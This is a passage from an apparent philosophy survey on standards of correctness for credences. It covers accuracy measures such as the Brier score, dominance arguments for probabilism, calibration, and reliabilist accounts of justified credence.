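Moon and Jackson therefore use *epistemic* probability, which is roughly how likely something is from a person's point of view. Before doing the multiplication, Fred can truly say that it is very unlikely that 567 × 123 = 69,741. The equation is correct and could not have been otherwise, so its probability in any more objective sense would be 1.

This helps with a common objection, which is that someone can have a credence of 1/2 without believing that the chance is 1/2. Suppose someone thinks the present state of the atmosphere already settles whether it will rain tomorrow. She thinks the chance of rain is either 0 or 1, but she has no idea which, so her credence is 1/2. Moon and Jackson discuss a mathematical version, in which Fred has a credence of 1/2 in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, though he knows the conjecture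 is either necessarily true or necessarily false. They answer that Fred can still believe that, given his evidence, the conjecture is as likely to be true as false. In the same way, the person in the first example can believe that, given her evidence, it is as likely to rain as not.

Moon and Jackson find another case more challenging. A trustworthy genie tells Sally that her complicated evidence either strongly supports *p* or strongly counts against it, but doesn't say which. Sally, it seems, could have a credence of about 0.5 in *p* while denying that the epistemic probability is 0.5. Moon and Jackson reply that the genie's testimony is also evidence, and that her evidence as a whole supports *p* and its negation equally. But the genie could have been talking about *all* of her evidence, including his own testimony. They would then have to rely on their alternative reply, that Sally doesn't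 have a credence of 0.5 and only acts as if the probability were 0.5.

Titelbaum's objection about young children applies to animals too. Moon and Jackson think a dog can believe that someone *might* give it a bone, and that this requires only a simple concept. It is harder to attribute such a belief to a bee that always tries the better of two nectar sources first, but they suggest that mechanisms in its nervous system produce this behaviour and that the bee itself has no credences. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) lists several further objections. One is that a person might be fairly confident of a proposition they can barely grasp, yet be unable to form the more complex thought that it is probable.

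Even if all of these objections fail, Moon and Jackson's view probably doesn't extend the truth norm as one might have hoped. Suppose Nadia is 70% confident that a museum is open on Mondays, because she read in her guidebook that seven in ten of the city's museums are. This one is closed on Mondays. On their view, Nadia believes that the museum is 70% likely to be open, and her belief is correct if and only if the museum is 70% likely to be open.

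Moon and Jackson offer several rough analyses of epistemic probability without choosing between them. On one analysis, something is probable for a person if her total evidence supports it well. Nadia's credence is then correct if her evidence supports, to degree 0.7, the claim that the museum is open. But this would make correctness the same as justification, and careful reasoning would guarantee correctness, which it did not do in Rosa's case.

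On another analysis, whether a credence is correct depends on how well the person's *knowledge* supports the claim. If the guidebook contained a misprint and only four in ten museums opened on Mondays, Nadia would not know that seven in ten did, and her credence might be incorrect even though it was reasonable. But her mistake would be about the other museums in the city, and whether this one was open would still not determine whether her credence was correct.

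If a credence is instead a belief about objective chance, its correctness would depend on the museum's actual hours. But if those hours are already fixed, the chance that the museum is open is either 0 or 1, and a credence of 0.7 would be incorrect in both cases.

### Credences as knowledge

Sarah Moss has asked how credences relate to knowledge. Epistemologists have traditionally assumed that knowledge involves belief and not credence, which would leave the study of rational credence largely unconnected to the study of knowledge. Moon and Jackson can easily connect the two, because if a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is a belief that the probability of heads is 0.5, it can be knowledge in the same way as any other belief.

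Moss also holds that credences can be knowledge, but she rejects the view that they are beliefs in propositions about probability. A proposition is something that is true or false. Moss thinks the content of a belief is instead a set of probability spaces, each of which assigns probabilities to possibilities. On this view, someone who says that it will probably rain expresses confidence in rain rather than describing a further fact about how likely it is. Similarly, some philosophers think that calling an action wrong expresses disapproval of it rather than describing it.

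Nadia's 70% confidence could therefore be knowledge on either view, even though the museum is closed. She can't know that the museum is open, but that isn't the content of her confidence. For Moon and Jackson, she may know that it was 0.7 likely to be open. For Moss, the content is not a proposition, so the truth norm as we have stated it does not apply. A follower of Moss could look for a counterpart of truth that applies to such contents, or could treat knowledge as the standard for credences.

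### Seventy per cent confidence in a closed museum

Suppose Nadia is confident that the museum is open on Monday, but she goes and finds the doors locked. On the threshold view, her confidence was incorrect only if it was high enough to count as a belief. If the threshold depends on the stakes, the same confidence might count as a belief when the museum is a five-minute walk away but not when she has to pay for a long taxi ride.

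On Ross and Schroeder's view, whether she was wrong about the museum depends on how she planned her day. If she allowed for the chance that it was closed and chose a nearby café as a backup, she was not wrong. If she arranged to meet a friend inside without considering that it might be closed, she was probably treating it as true that the museum was open, which would make her wrong. Most dualists could agree, and they would not count her 70% confidence itself as a mistake in either case.

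If her credence was a belief about probability, it was correct as long as her evidence made it 0.7 likely that the museum was open. If she had instead believed that the *chance* of its being open was 0.7, she would have been wrong, and equally wrong if she had found it open.

Of these views, only the threshold view with a low threshold makes Nadia's credence incorrect merely because the museum was closed. Still, her confidence seems worse than it could have been. Someone only 30% confident that the museum was open would have been closer to the truth, and someone 99% confident would have been further from it.

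## Accuracy: closeness to the truth as the standard for credences

Joyce bases his standard for credences on comparisons like the one between Nadia and someone less confident that the museum was open. He accepts a truth norm for outright beliefs but thinks credences fit the facts differently, so a credence can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong.

### From the truth norm to a norm of accuracy

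Joyce states the norm for outright belief as an aim. A rational person must strive for the best balance she can reach between believing truths, which is good, and believing falsehoods, which is bad. Having no opinion is worse than believing a truth and better than believing a falsehood.

For credences, he proposes the *Norm of Gradational Accuracy*, under which a rational person must judge her credences by their accuracy. Accuracy rises with her confidence in truths and falls with her confidence in falsehoods. She must also try to have credences that, in her best judgment, are likely to be at least as accurate overall as any others she might adopt.

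The two norms differ as guessing differs from estimating. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce considers the proposition that the top card of a well-shuffled pack is a spade. The only sensible guesses at its truth value are 1 and 0, but 1/4 is a fine estimate, and Joyce takes a credence to be an estimate.

The most accurate credences possible would be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, but Joyce thinks people should rarely have only extreme credences. Being certain of a falsehood is the worst way to be wrong, so someone who cannot tell which propositions are true does better with intermediate credences.

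### The Brier score for one proposition

To say how much a person should hedge, we need a way of measuring inaccuracy. The best-known measure is the *Brier score*, named after a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for forecasts such as "the chance of rain is 30%". For a single proposition, it is the square of the gap between the credence and the truth value:

penalty = (truth value − credence)²

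A lower penalty means a more accurate credence. Nadia's credence of 0.7 that the museum was open receives a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49, because the museum was closed. If it had been open, the penalty would have been 0.3² = 0.09. With the museum closed, a credence of 0.99 would have received a penalty of about 0.98.

Squaring the gap makes the penalty *strictly proper*, which means that a person's expected penalty, calculated from her own credence, is lowest only when she reports exactly that credence. To find the expected penalty, we multiply the penalty in each case by how likely she thinks that case is, and add the results. The last column below shows the expected penalty for someone who thinks a proposition *p* is 70% likely.

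| Credence reported | Penalty if *p* is true | Penalty if *p* is false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She expects to do best by reporting 0.7. This holds for any credence. If her credence is *b* and she reports *r*, her expected penalty is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)².

The first part comes from her uncertainty, and she cannot reduce it by reporting a different number. The second part is zero only if she reports *b*.

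If we used the plain gap instead of its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. She would do best to claim certainty, even though she thinks there is a 30% chance that *p* is false.

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage used this property in an imaginary game that Joyce describes. A miser gets a dollar for assigning numbers to a list of propositions, then repays part of it according to how far the numbers are from the propositions' truth values. If the penalty is strictly proper, she makes the most money on average by reporting her real credences.

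The miser wants money, so she will try to minimise any penalty the game imposes. Joyce is interested in believers, who have no reason to care about a penalty unless it measures inaccuracy. Strict propriety matters for believers too, because if the plain gap between credence and truth value were the right measure of inaccuracy, a person with a credence of 0.7 would expect certainty to be more accurate. The Norm of Gradational Accuracy would then require her to become certain without any new evidence.

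### Credences that do worse whatever happens

Joyce mainly wants to show that rational credences obey the laws of probability. He can't use expected penalties to show this, because calculating an expectation only makes sense for someone whose credences already obey those laws. He makes this objection to an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz. Joyce's own argument compares penalties case by case instead of averaging them.

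Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition X and 0.2 in its negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.8. We can compare her average Brier penalty over the two propositions with that of someone whose credences are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Credences in X and not-X | Average penalty if X is true | Average penalty if X is false |
|---|---|---|
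| 0.6 and 0.2 | (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10 | (0.36 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09 | (0.49 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.49 |

The second pair does better in both cases. In the miser's game, it would save her a cent whatever happened. Philosophers say that the second pair *dominates* the first, meaning that it has a lower penalty in every possible case. De Finetti proved that with quadratic penalties like the Brier score, for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey the laws and dominate them. A person whose credences obey the laws expects any alternative to do worse. She could not expect that of an alternative that did better in every case, so nothing dominates her credences.

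If the Brier score measures inaccuracy, a person whose credences break the laws of probability is less accurate than she could have been, and she can work this out without knowing any facts about X. This seems a good reason to call her credences irrational.

But dominance does very little to determine which credences she should have instead. If her evidence strongly favours not-X, moving to 0.7 and 0.3 would be a mistake. Halim, who was 90% confident of sun because he likes it, can avoid dominance just by being 10% confident that it won't be sunny. His credences would then obey the laws of probability, so no others would be sure to be more accurate, but they would still be unjustified.

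The argument also depends on the measure. With the plain gap as the measure, both pairs in the table have an average penalty of 0.30 if X is true and 0.70 if X is false, so neither dominates the other. Joyce's 1998 paper therefore sets out constraints that any reasonable measure must satisfy, but in *Accuracy and Coherence* he concedes that not all of them were well justified.

In the later paper, Joyce also uses the ban on dominated credences to test accuracy scores. If a score implies that some dominated credences are irrational, but we are sure they are rational, he thinks we should conclude that the score is flawed. So the argument from dominance can persuade only people who already accept that the score captures what is valuable about credences.

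### Disagreements about the measure

Many other penalties are strictly proper. One is the *logarithmic score*, which is the negative logarithm of the credence a person gave to whatever turned out to be true. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 dominate 0.6 and 0.2 on both this score and the Brier score. But one person can be more accurate overall than another on one score and less accurate on the other.

Suppose Ben is certain of one truth and 99.9% confident of one falsehood, while Carla is 25% confident of the truth and 75% confident of the falsehood. Ben's average Brier penalty is lower, about 0.50 to Carla's 0.56. But Carla's average logarithmic penalty is much lower, about 1.39 to Ben's 3.45. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so near-certainty in one falsehood can outweigh many accurate credences.

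Wedgwood argues for the Brier score or another quadratic score like it. He thinks a measure of how incorrect someone's credences are should be strictly proper, separable and symmetric. A separable measure builds the total from a score for each credence. On the usual definition, a measure is symmetric if the extra expected penalty for having a credence of 0.9 when 0.7 would be best is the same as for having 0.7 when 0.9 would be best. With the Brier score, this penalty is 0.04 in both cases, but with the logarithmic score it is about 0.15 in the first and 0.12 in the second. Whether this counts against the logarithmic score depends on whether overconfidence is a worse fault than underconfidence, which people may reasonably disagree about.

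Joyce thinks accuracy may be too vague to have one right measure. He relies only on what all reasonable measures have in common, much as one can say that a man with no hair is bald without deciding how many hairs make the difference. By every reasonable measure, Nadia's credence was less accurate than a credence of 0.3, but what these measures have in common doesn't settle whether Ben or Carla did better.

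A more radical proposal avoids numerical scores and returns to guessing. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) treats credences as accurate to the extent that they license true guesses. If you had to choose one of two propositions and cared only about choosing a true one, your credences would license choosing the one you were more confident in. The result affects your accuracy only if exactly one of the propositions is true, because otherwise both choices would be right or both would be wrong.

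Nadia would guess that the museum is open, and so would someone with a credence of 0.99. Both would be wrong, but we can distinguish them with another question. Suppose they both have a credence of 0.75 that the top card of a shuffled pack is not a heart, and it isn't. If they have to choose between "the museum is open" and "the card is not a heart", Nadia will choose the card and be right, while the other person will choose the museum and be wrong. Nadia is therefore more accurate on this question, and she also has the better Brier score.

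Horowitz hopes to avoid some objections to numerical scores. Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard have each argued that these scores measure a kind of value that goes far beyond accuracy. Her account has the advantage that every guess is true or false, which brings back something like correctness. But this correctness applies to the guess rather than the credence, and a single credence can license true guesses about some questions and false guesses about others.

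### Whether falling short of the ideal is bad

On all of these measures, the ideal is to be certain of every truth, so every credence between 0 and 1 falls short. Suppose that before a fair coin is tossed, you have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Your Brier penalty will be 0.25 whichever way it lands. Someone who is certain of heads for no reason will have a penalty of 0 if it lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

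If the coin lands heads, her credence was more accurate than yours. A defender of accuracy has to accept this, just as a defender of the truth norm accepts that Tom was right about when the shop closed, even though he based his belief on his lucky number. But it doesn't follow that your credence was bad.

Some of Joyce's remarks might suggest that your credence in heads was irrational. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, he says that if we accept a score as the right measure of epistemic merit, we must think that credences that score poorly are defective in some way. If they score poorly as a matter of necessity, he says, the defect is irrationality. Your credence was certain to receive a penalty of 0.25, so it might seem to have this defect.

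But Joyce makes this idea precise in terms of dominance, and no other credence dominates yours. You were sure to miss the ideal, but a higher credence in heads would have been further from it if the coin had landed tails, and a lower one would have been further from it if the coin had landed heads. Calculated from your credence, the expected penalty for the person who was certain was 0.5, twice yours.

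The claim that poor scores are defects requires a threshold for poor scores, which the Brier score doesn't provide. One could set it at 0.25, because anyone can get that score by having a credence of 0.5. Nadia's credence would then be bad because the museum was closed, but it would have been good if the museum had been open. But this threshold comes from a decision about what to compare her with, and the score implies only that her credence was 0.49 from perfect.

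Joyce's norm therefore differs somewhat from the truth norm. If only perfectly accurate credences counted as correct, anyone who was uncertain would fail. But a careful thinker could never fail if meeting the Norm of Gradational Accuracy were enough, because that norm requires only her best judgment. Accuracy itself avoids both problems, because it depends on the facts and even a careful thinker's credences can be more or less accurate, but it doesn't set a point at which a credence becomes correct.

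### Wedgwood on degrees of incorrectness

In *Epistemic Teleology*, Wedgwood keeps the truth norm's account of when a belief is correct and adds that incorrectness comes in degrees. He points out that people rarely call one belief "less correct" than another, but they do say that someone is "slightly wrong" or "utterly wrong". On this view, more confidence makes a belief less incorrect if the proposition is true and more incorrect if it is false.

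He also holds that a correct belief is good in one way and an incorrect belief is bad in a corresponding way. If so, your credence of 0.5 in heads was somewhat bad in that respect, however the coin landed. Rationality is a different value, and on the approach he explores, it depends on how incorrect one should expect a set of credences to be, compared with the alternatives. Your credence had the lowest expected incorrectness, so it was fully rational even though it was partly incorrect.

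This is a plausible way to separate the two kinds of assessment, but it stretches the word "incorrect". If Nadia had found the museum open, nobody would have told her she had been slightly wrong to be 70% confident, though someone might have said she could have been surer. "Inaccurate" describes this shortfall without suggesting she made a mistake.

Wedgwood extends the idea to a person's whole set of credences. He treats the set's incorrectness as some kind of weighted sum of the incorrectness of each credence, giving more weight to credences about more important propositions. One set can therefore be better overall than another even if it contains a worse credence about a particular proposition.

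Selim Berker objects to trade-offs of this kind and compares them with those in utilitarianism. If we add up welfare, a world where nine people have 100 units each and one has 10 is better than a world where all ten have 90, because its total is 910 rather than 900. In the same way, a thinker's success on nine questions could make up for a terrible credence on the tenth.

Wedgwood is interested in the value a belief has in its own right, and he does not hold that a belief becomes good by leading to other accurate beliefs. So a terrible credence is no less incorrect when other credences make up for it in the total. For our question, the incorrectness of each credence matters more than the total.

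### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

So far we have assumed that we know which credences would be ideal. Jennifer Carr disputes this in *Against the Truth Norm*, which her research page lists as work in progress. She argues that there is no acceptable way to spell out the claim that one ought to believe all and only truths, or to be certain of them, if some of those truths are about one's own beliefs. Her argument is meant to apply even to ideal thinkers, who don't have the limits of human minds.

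On the simplest reading, a person ought to be certain of whatever is true. This brings back the blindspot problem, because Ana, in her windowless room, ought then to be certain both that it is raining and that she is not certain it is raining.

If Ana ought instead to believe what she would believe in an ideal world, where she believed every truth, then she ought to believe that she is omniscient. That belief would be true in the ideal world, but it is false now. It also would not follow that she ought to believe that cats exist, since an omniscient Ana could live in a world without cats.

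To keep the cats, we might look only at the ideal world most similar to the actual one. In that world, Ana knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers. If she is as open there as she actually is, she will tell her mother, so the actual Ana ought to believe that she will tell her mother the winning numbers. If she keeps quiet there, the actual Ana ought to believe that she is strangely secretive. If her omniscience lasts only a moment, the actual Ana ought to believe that she is about to lose almost all of her beliefs. None of these beliefs would be true, and the actual Ana is not at fault for lacking them.

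A defender of accuracy might ask only for the most accurate credences *possible*. Carr replies that which credences are possible depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold every fact fixed, including a person's credences, then the only credences she could have are the ones she has, and everybody satisfies the norm. If we leave some facts open, we have to choose which ones, and Carr thinks any choice will be arbitrary.

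Suppose the fair coin lands heads, and nobody has a credence above 0.5 that it will. If we hold that second fact fixed, the most accurate credence you can have in heads is 0.5, but you can still have a credence of 0 in tails. The most accurate credences available to you therefore break the laws of probability, because they sum to 0.5 rather than 1.

Carr uses a result by Clinton Castro and Olav Vassend to show that measuring inaccuracy by distance from ideals like this one would make the ordinary attitude to a coin toss irrational. Suppose you have credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and are certain that nobody is more than 50% confident of heads. Other credences then dominate yours, meaning that they are closer to the ideal in every case. On a squared measure, for example, your credences are dominated by credences of 0.3 in heads, 0.4 in tails, 0.9 that nobody is more than 50% confident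 of heads, and 0.1 that somebody is.

Joyce could avoid this by always measuring distance from the actual truth values, even when nobody could have credences that matched them. Your credence in heads would then be as reasonable as it seemed before. But the ideal would sometimes be a set of credences that nobody could have without making one of them inaccurate, and it is hard to see how anyone could be required to have those.

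Carr also rejects the prohibition on false belief, which survived the blindspot objection. She argues that if avoiding false beliefs were all we objectively ought to do, the rational policy would be to believe nothing, since any belief risks being false. This is a good objection to treating the prohibition as a complete account of the epistemic ideal. The objection is less damaging to someone who thinks the prohibition is only one norm among several, or who uses it only to say when a belief is incorrect.

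Carr describes her argument as inductive because she rejects a series of readings and infers that no good one exists. Bradley (2025), in *Contextualism and the truth norm*, argues that in one sense we should believe what is true, and in another we should believe what is rational. On his view, what "ought" means depends on a goal and a set of possible worlds, both of which can vary with context. But someone who takes this approach still has to say which worlds are relevant when a person's own credences are among the facts, and this is where Carr's difficulties arise.

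One could also exclude beliefs about one's own beliefs. Carr thinks this is ad hoc, because whether people are secretive or generous depends partly on what they believe, and truths about such traits matter as much as any others. She allows that the restriction is harmless for many purposes, such as the philosophy of science. It also seems harmless for Nadia, whose credence doesn't affect when the museum opens.

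Carr accepts that one set of credences can be better than another because it is closer to the truth, and that it may be irrational to have dominated credences. She denies only that we *ought* to have the credences closest to the truth. If she is right, Nadia's credence was worse than 0.3 would have been, but she did not violate any requirement merely by falling short of the ideal. This fits the fair coin well, since your credence of 0.5 fell short of certainty, but you were not required to have a different one.

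### Measuring accuracy against what is known

Another response is to change the ideal. Some philosophers think that a belief ought to amount to knowledge, not just be true. Suppose someone has a hunch that a fair coin will land heads, gives heads a credence of 0.95, and turns out to be right. Her Brier penalty is 0.0025, a hundredth of the penalty for a credence of 0.5. Anyone who thinks she doesn't deserve such a good score might prefer to compare her credence with what she knew, because she didn't know that the coin would land heads.

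Carr argues that her objections also apply to a norm that one ought to know whatever one believes. One can satisfy this norm, too, by believing nothing. It would also forbid people to believe that some of their beliefs fall short of knowledge, although most of us have excellent evidence that some of ours do.

Credences raise a further problem, because the measure needs a target for propositions that nobody knows to be true or false. One option is to use 1 for what a person knows and 0 for everything else. Before a coin toss, you know neither that the coin will land heads nor that it will land tails, so the ideal credence in each would be 0. But you know that it will land one way or the other, so the ideal credence in that would be 1, and these credences together would break the laws of probability.

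The other obvious target is the probability of each proposition given what the person knows. For heads, that is 0.5, which your credence matches exactly. The lucky hunch now scores worse than your credence, as it should. But how the coin lands no longer affects either score, so the scores no longer measure closeness to the truth.

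## Matching frequencies or chances instead of truth

A credence of 0.7 that it will rain cannot match the truth value of that claim, which is either 1 or 0. But it can exactly match the frequency of rain, if it rains on 70% of the days when the person has that credence, or the actual chance of rain, if that chance is 70%. Some philosophers think that such a match plays the same role for credences that truth plays for outright beliefs.

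### Calibration as success

Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, describes a meteorologist who announces a probability of 0.8 for rain. If the day stays dry, he has no reason to be ashamed, because one day's weather does not make his forecast correct or incorrect. To judge him, we need something like a year of forecasts. They are perfectly calibrated if it rained on 80% of the days for which he announced 0.8, 60% of those for which he announced 0.6, and so on. For van Fraassen, calibration has the role in assessing forecasts that truth has in assessing a scientific theory.

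The same standard applies to a thinker who never states her credences and to a process for forming credences, such as judging the weather by how the sky looks.

Van Fraassen asks of any attitude whether it is reasonable and whether events vindicate it. If you decide to see a play, the reviews you have read help make the decision reasonable, but only the performance can vindicate it. He holds that a decision is unreasonable if you could work out in advance that nothing would vindicate it. So if calibration is what vindicates credences, credences that could not possibly be calibrated are unreasonable.

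A person with a credence in only one proposition could be calibrated only if she were certain. Van Fraassen therefore asks whether her credence could come as close to calibration as we like if we added more cases of the same kind. In *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, Mahtani gives the example of someone who looks at one face-down card and has a credence of 1/4 that it is a diamond. If we add the other 51 cards and give her the same credence about each, she is perfectly calibrated, so her original credence was *potentially calibrated*.

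The added cases have to be relevantly similar, or a person could hide bad credences among good ones. Suppose she has a credence of 1/6 that it will rain, 1/6 that it won't, and 1/6 in an ace on each of a thousand rolls of a fair die. Together, these credences will probably be well calibrated, but the first two are absurd. So van Fraassen adds only cases where she would have the same credences on every question under discussion, and he checks each question separately.

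With these restrictions, van Fraassen can derive the laws of probability. Take someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. In any collection of similar days, the proportions of rainy and dry days sum to 1, but her credences sum to 0.8. The gaps between her credences and the frequencies must therefore total at least 0.2, however many days we add. Van Fraassen proves that every violation of the laws of probability leaves a gap of this kind. He also proves, conversely, that if a person's credences obey the laws, we can always imagine a large enough collection of days in which the frequencies are as close to her credences as we like.

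Like Joyce's argument for the same laws, this one permits many different credences. Nadia's credence of 0.7 that the museum was open was potentially calibrated, but 0.99 would have been too. Potential calibration does not depend on the actual weather or on any museum's actual hours, so only actual calibration could be the counterpart of truth.

### Caie's self-referential sentence

Michael Caie argues that even potential calibration is too much to require. Mahtani explains Caie's main example, which uses a sentence that amounts to "Annie's credence that this sentence is true is below 0.5." Annie is certain that the sentence is true exactly when her credence in it is below 0.5.

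If Annie's credence is 0.3, the sentence is true, and so is any similar sentence we add, because she must have a credence of 0.3 in each of those too. The frequency of truth is always 1, so her credence never gets close to it. If her credence is 0.5 or higher, all of the sentences are false and the frequency is always 0. No credence in the sentence is potentially calibrated, so on van Fraassen's principle Annie is irrational if she has any credence in it. But the sentence is not paradoxical, and she can have a credence in it without breaking the laws of probability.

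Mahtani compares this to a blindspot and suggests a repair. Annie's credences can be extended to match the frequencies, but only if the extended credences are not hers. We could therefore ask whether a set of credences could be calibrated considered on its own, ignoring whether it could be calibrated while she has it.

Caie replied in the comments that this is the best way to save the argument. But he found it hard to see why it should matter whether credences can be calibrated in this sense unless calibration is a goal for the person who has them. If it is a goal, he thinks Annie should get as close to the frequencies as she can, and he notes that such advice sometimes leads to credences that break the laws of probability. This might happen to Annie. She gets closest with a credence of 0.5, which makes the sentence false and its negation true. She should then be certain of the negation,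 so her two credences add up to 1.5 and break the laws that the argument was meant to support.

Setting aside propositions about a person's own credences can avoid the problem, as it can with Ana's blindspot. Objections to calibration about ordinary matters, such as the weather, are harder to avoid.

### Calibration without insight

Suppose a forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city, and every morning she announces a 20% chance of rain without looking at the latest data. She will be well calibrated in the long run, but her forecasts will never help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang credits this point to several writers on forecasting, including Teddy Seidenfeld in a 1985 paper on calibration and scoring rules.

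A person can even be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge. If she considers each proposition along with its negation, exactly half of them are true, so giving each a credence of 0.5 guarantees that she is perfectly calibrated. In *What is justified credence?*, Richard Pettigrew compares her with someone who has a credence of 0.99 in one proposition and 0.01 in its negation. This person is guaranteed not to be perfectly calibrated on the pair, even if the proposition is true and she is nearly right about both.

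A forecaster can also improve her calibration by announcing numbers she does not believe. Suppose Ella has announced a 0.8 chance of rain on four days, and it rained on all four. On the fifth morning the sky is clear and her credence in rain is only 0.1. If she announces 0.8 anyway and it stays dry, it will have rained on four of the five days for which she announced 0.8, and she will be perfectly calibrated, which she would not be if she honestly announced 0.1. Even if it rains, she will be better calibrated for having announced 0.8, because otherwise it would have rained on the only day for which she announced 0.1.

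The Brier score gives her no such incentive. Given her credence of 0.1, her expected penalty for the fifth day is 0.58 if she announces 0.8 and 0.09 if she announces 0.1. Ella can choose her announcements but not her credences. Even so, if calibration were all that mattered about credences, she would have reason to wish she were 80% confident of rain under a clear sky.

Van Fraassen treats informativeness as a second criterion alongside calibration. Forecasts are more informative when they are closer to 0 and 1, and the Brier score rewards this. He notes that philosophers of all kinds demand both informativeness and truth from a scientific theory. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, makes a similar point about outright belief. Someone who sees a tiger running towards him could form only the belief that either a tiger is running towards him or it isn't, which would be true but useless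 to him. If truth can still be the standard of correctness for beliefs, calibration could be the standard for credences even though calibrated credences can also be useless.

This answers the complaint about the 20% forecaster, but it doesn't help with Ella. Whether her fifth forecast improves her record depends on her first four, while a belief's truth doesn't depend in this way on the person's other beliefs.

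### Reliable ways of forming credences

Calibration may be better suited to assessing how a person forms her credences. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Looking out of the window is a reliable way to find out whether it is raining, unlike wishful thinking. Tang points out that we can't apply this directly to credences, since they are not in general true or false. It would be odd, for example, to call a credence of 0.5 that the streets are wet true or false.

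We could instead count how often a process produces credences in true propositions, but this wouldn't measure whether the credences are high enough. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but our credence in rain is 0.51 every day for a month. If it rains every day that month, all of these credences are in true propositions, but Tang thinks that none of them is justified, because we should have been much more confident.

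Another option is to measure a process by the average Brier penalty of the credences it produces. Dunn tests this idea with three processes for identifying birds. The first responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay. The second responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal, since berries are red too. The third responds to the same blue patches as the first, but with a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

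| Process | Credence | Share of propositions that are true | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Timid blue jay | 0.6 | 95% | 0.17 |

The timid process has a lower penalty than the cardinal process, even though a credence of 0.7 is the best response to a red patch and 0.6 is a poor response to a blue one. Dunn concludes that reliability for credences is calibration, and the blue jay and cardinal processes are both perfectly calibrated. For outright beliefs, he explains, a process that collects a high proportion of truths also matches the frequency of truth well. A process that produces credences can match the frequency exactly without collecting a high proportion of truths, because the frequency it matches can be middling.

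Dunn counts nearby possible cases as well as actual ones, so that luck isn't mistaken for reliability. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question. If Jane has always happened to come after a student he lied to, all her beliefs based on what he told her are true, but asking him was still not a reliable way to find things out.

On Dunn's account, two equally reliable processes can give different credences about the same matter. Suppose 100 patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. For every patient, one diagnostic process gives a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. Another process also takes pain into account. It gives 0.9 for the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a broken finger, and 0.5 for the other 50, 25 of whom do. If these proportions are not accidental, both processes are perfectly calibrated.

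Any doctor would prefer the method that asks about pain. Dunn agrees, but says its advantage is that it better separates truths from falsehoods, not that it is more reliable. The average Brier penalty is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and what he calls the *refinement score*, a penalty for failing to separate truths from falsehoods. Lower is better for both. Both methods score 0 for calibration, but the method that asks about pain scores 0.17 for refinement and the simpler one scores 0.21.

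### Which cases to count

Suppose a patient's finger is swollen and very painful but not broken. A credence of 0.7 matches the frequency of breaks among patients with swollen fingers, and a credence of 0.9 matches the frequency among those who are also in severe pain. To say which credence is a match, we have to decide which group's frequency to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, and for reliabilists it is part of the problem of how to describe the process that produces a belief.

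Tang illustrates the problem with Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and forms a credence of 0.9 that he was. We could count the cases in which Ida hears something from any person, from any teacher, from this teacher about Darwin, or from this teacher about Darwin in a low-pitched voice. The frequency of truth may differ between these groups. We can't count only her credences in this proposition, because Darwin either was or was not born in 1809. The frequency would then be 1 or 0, and no credence in between could be justified.

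Tang borrows a partial answer from William Alston, who holds that the relevant group depends on the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If Ida's mind responds to what her teacher says about Darwin and ignores the pitch of the teacher's voice, then we should count everything the teacher tells her about Darwin, at any pitch. This answer assumes that a single definite mechanism produced her credence, and Alston does not fully defend that assumption. Tang does not claim to have solved the problem, but he notes that it affects reliabilism about outright belief just as much.

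Van Fraassen thinks philosophers shouldn't look for a rule that picks the right group, because rationality limits people's choices without dictating them. He imagines reading in an almanac that about one day in five in Toronto has some precipitation, and settling on a credence of 1/5 that there will be some today. He then looks out at a cold, overcast December day and settles on 1/3 for snow. Each number may match a real frequency, but snow is a kind of precipitation, so snow can't be more likely than precipitation. The laws of probability require him to change at least one of his credences but don't determine which one.

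### Grounds, and why a match should matter

Tang thinks that calibration alone neglects evidence, so he includes evidence in his account. On his account, a credence is justified if it is based on some ground, such as an experience or testimony, and roughly equals the objective probability that the proposition is true given that ground. By "objective probability" he means how often such propositions would be true over many similar cases, including hypothetical ones. Suppose we know that Jack tells the truth 60% of the time, and he says that Jill is ill. If we have no other evidence, a credence of 0.6 that she is ill is justified, even if she is well.

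Tang adds that the person must not have fuller evidence that supports a different number. If you seem to see an elephant but remember taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants, you shouldn't be confident that one is there. The forecaster who always announces 20% also violates this condition if she ignores weather data she has.

Pettigrew thinks this condition is not quite right. Suppose Persi rolls a fair die and tells you that it landed on 2 or 3. He tells me separately that it landed below 4 and that it landed above 1. We now know the same things, and we both still have a credence of 0.5 in an even number, based only on the die being fair. But one of my pieces of evidence, that the number is below 4, would by itself support a credence of 1/3, so Tang's account implies that your credence is justified and mine isn't. Pettigrew prefers to ask separately whether a credence fits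 the ground it is based on and whether it fits all of the person's evidence.

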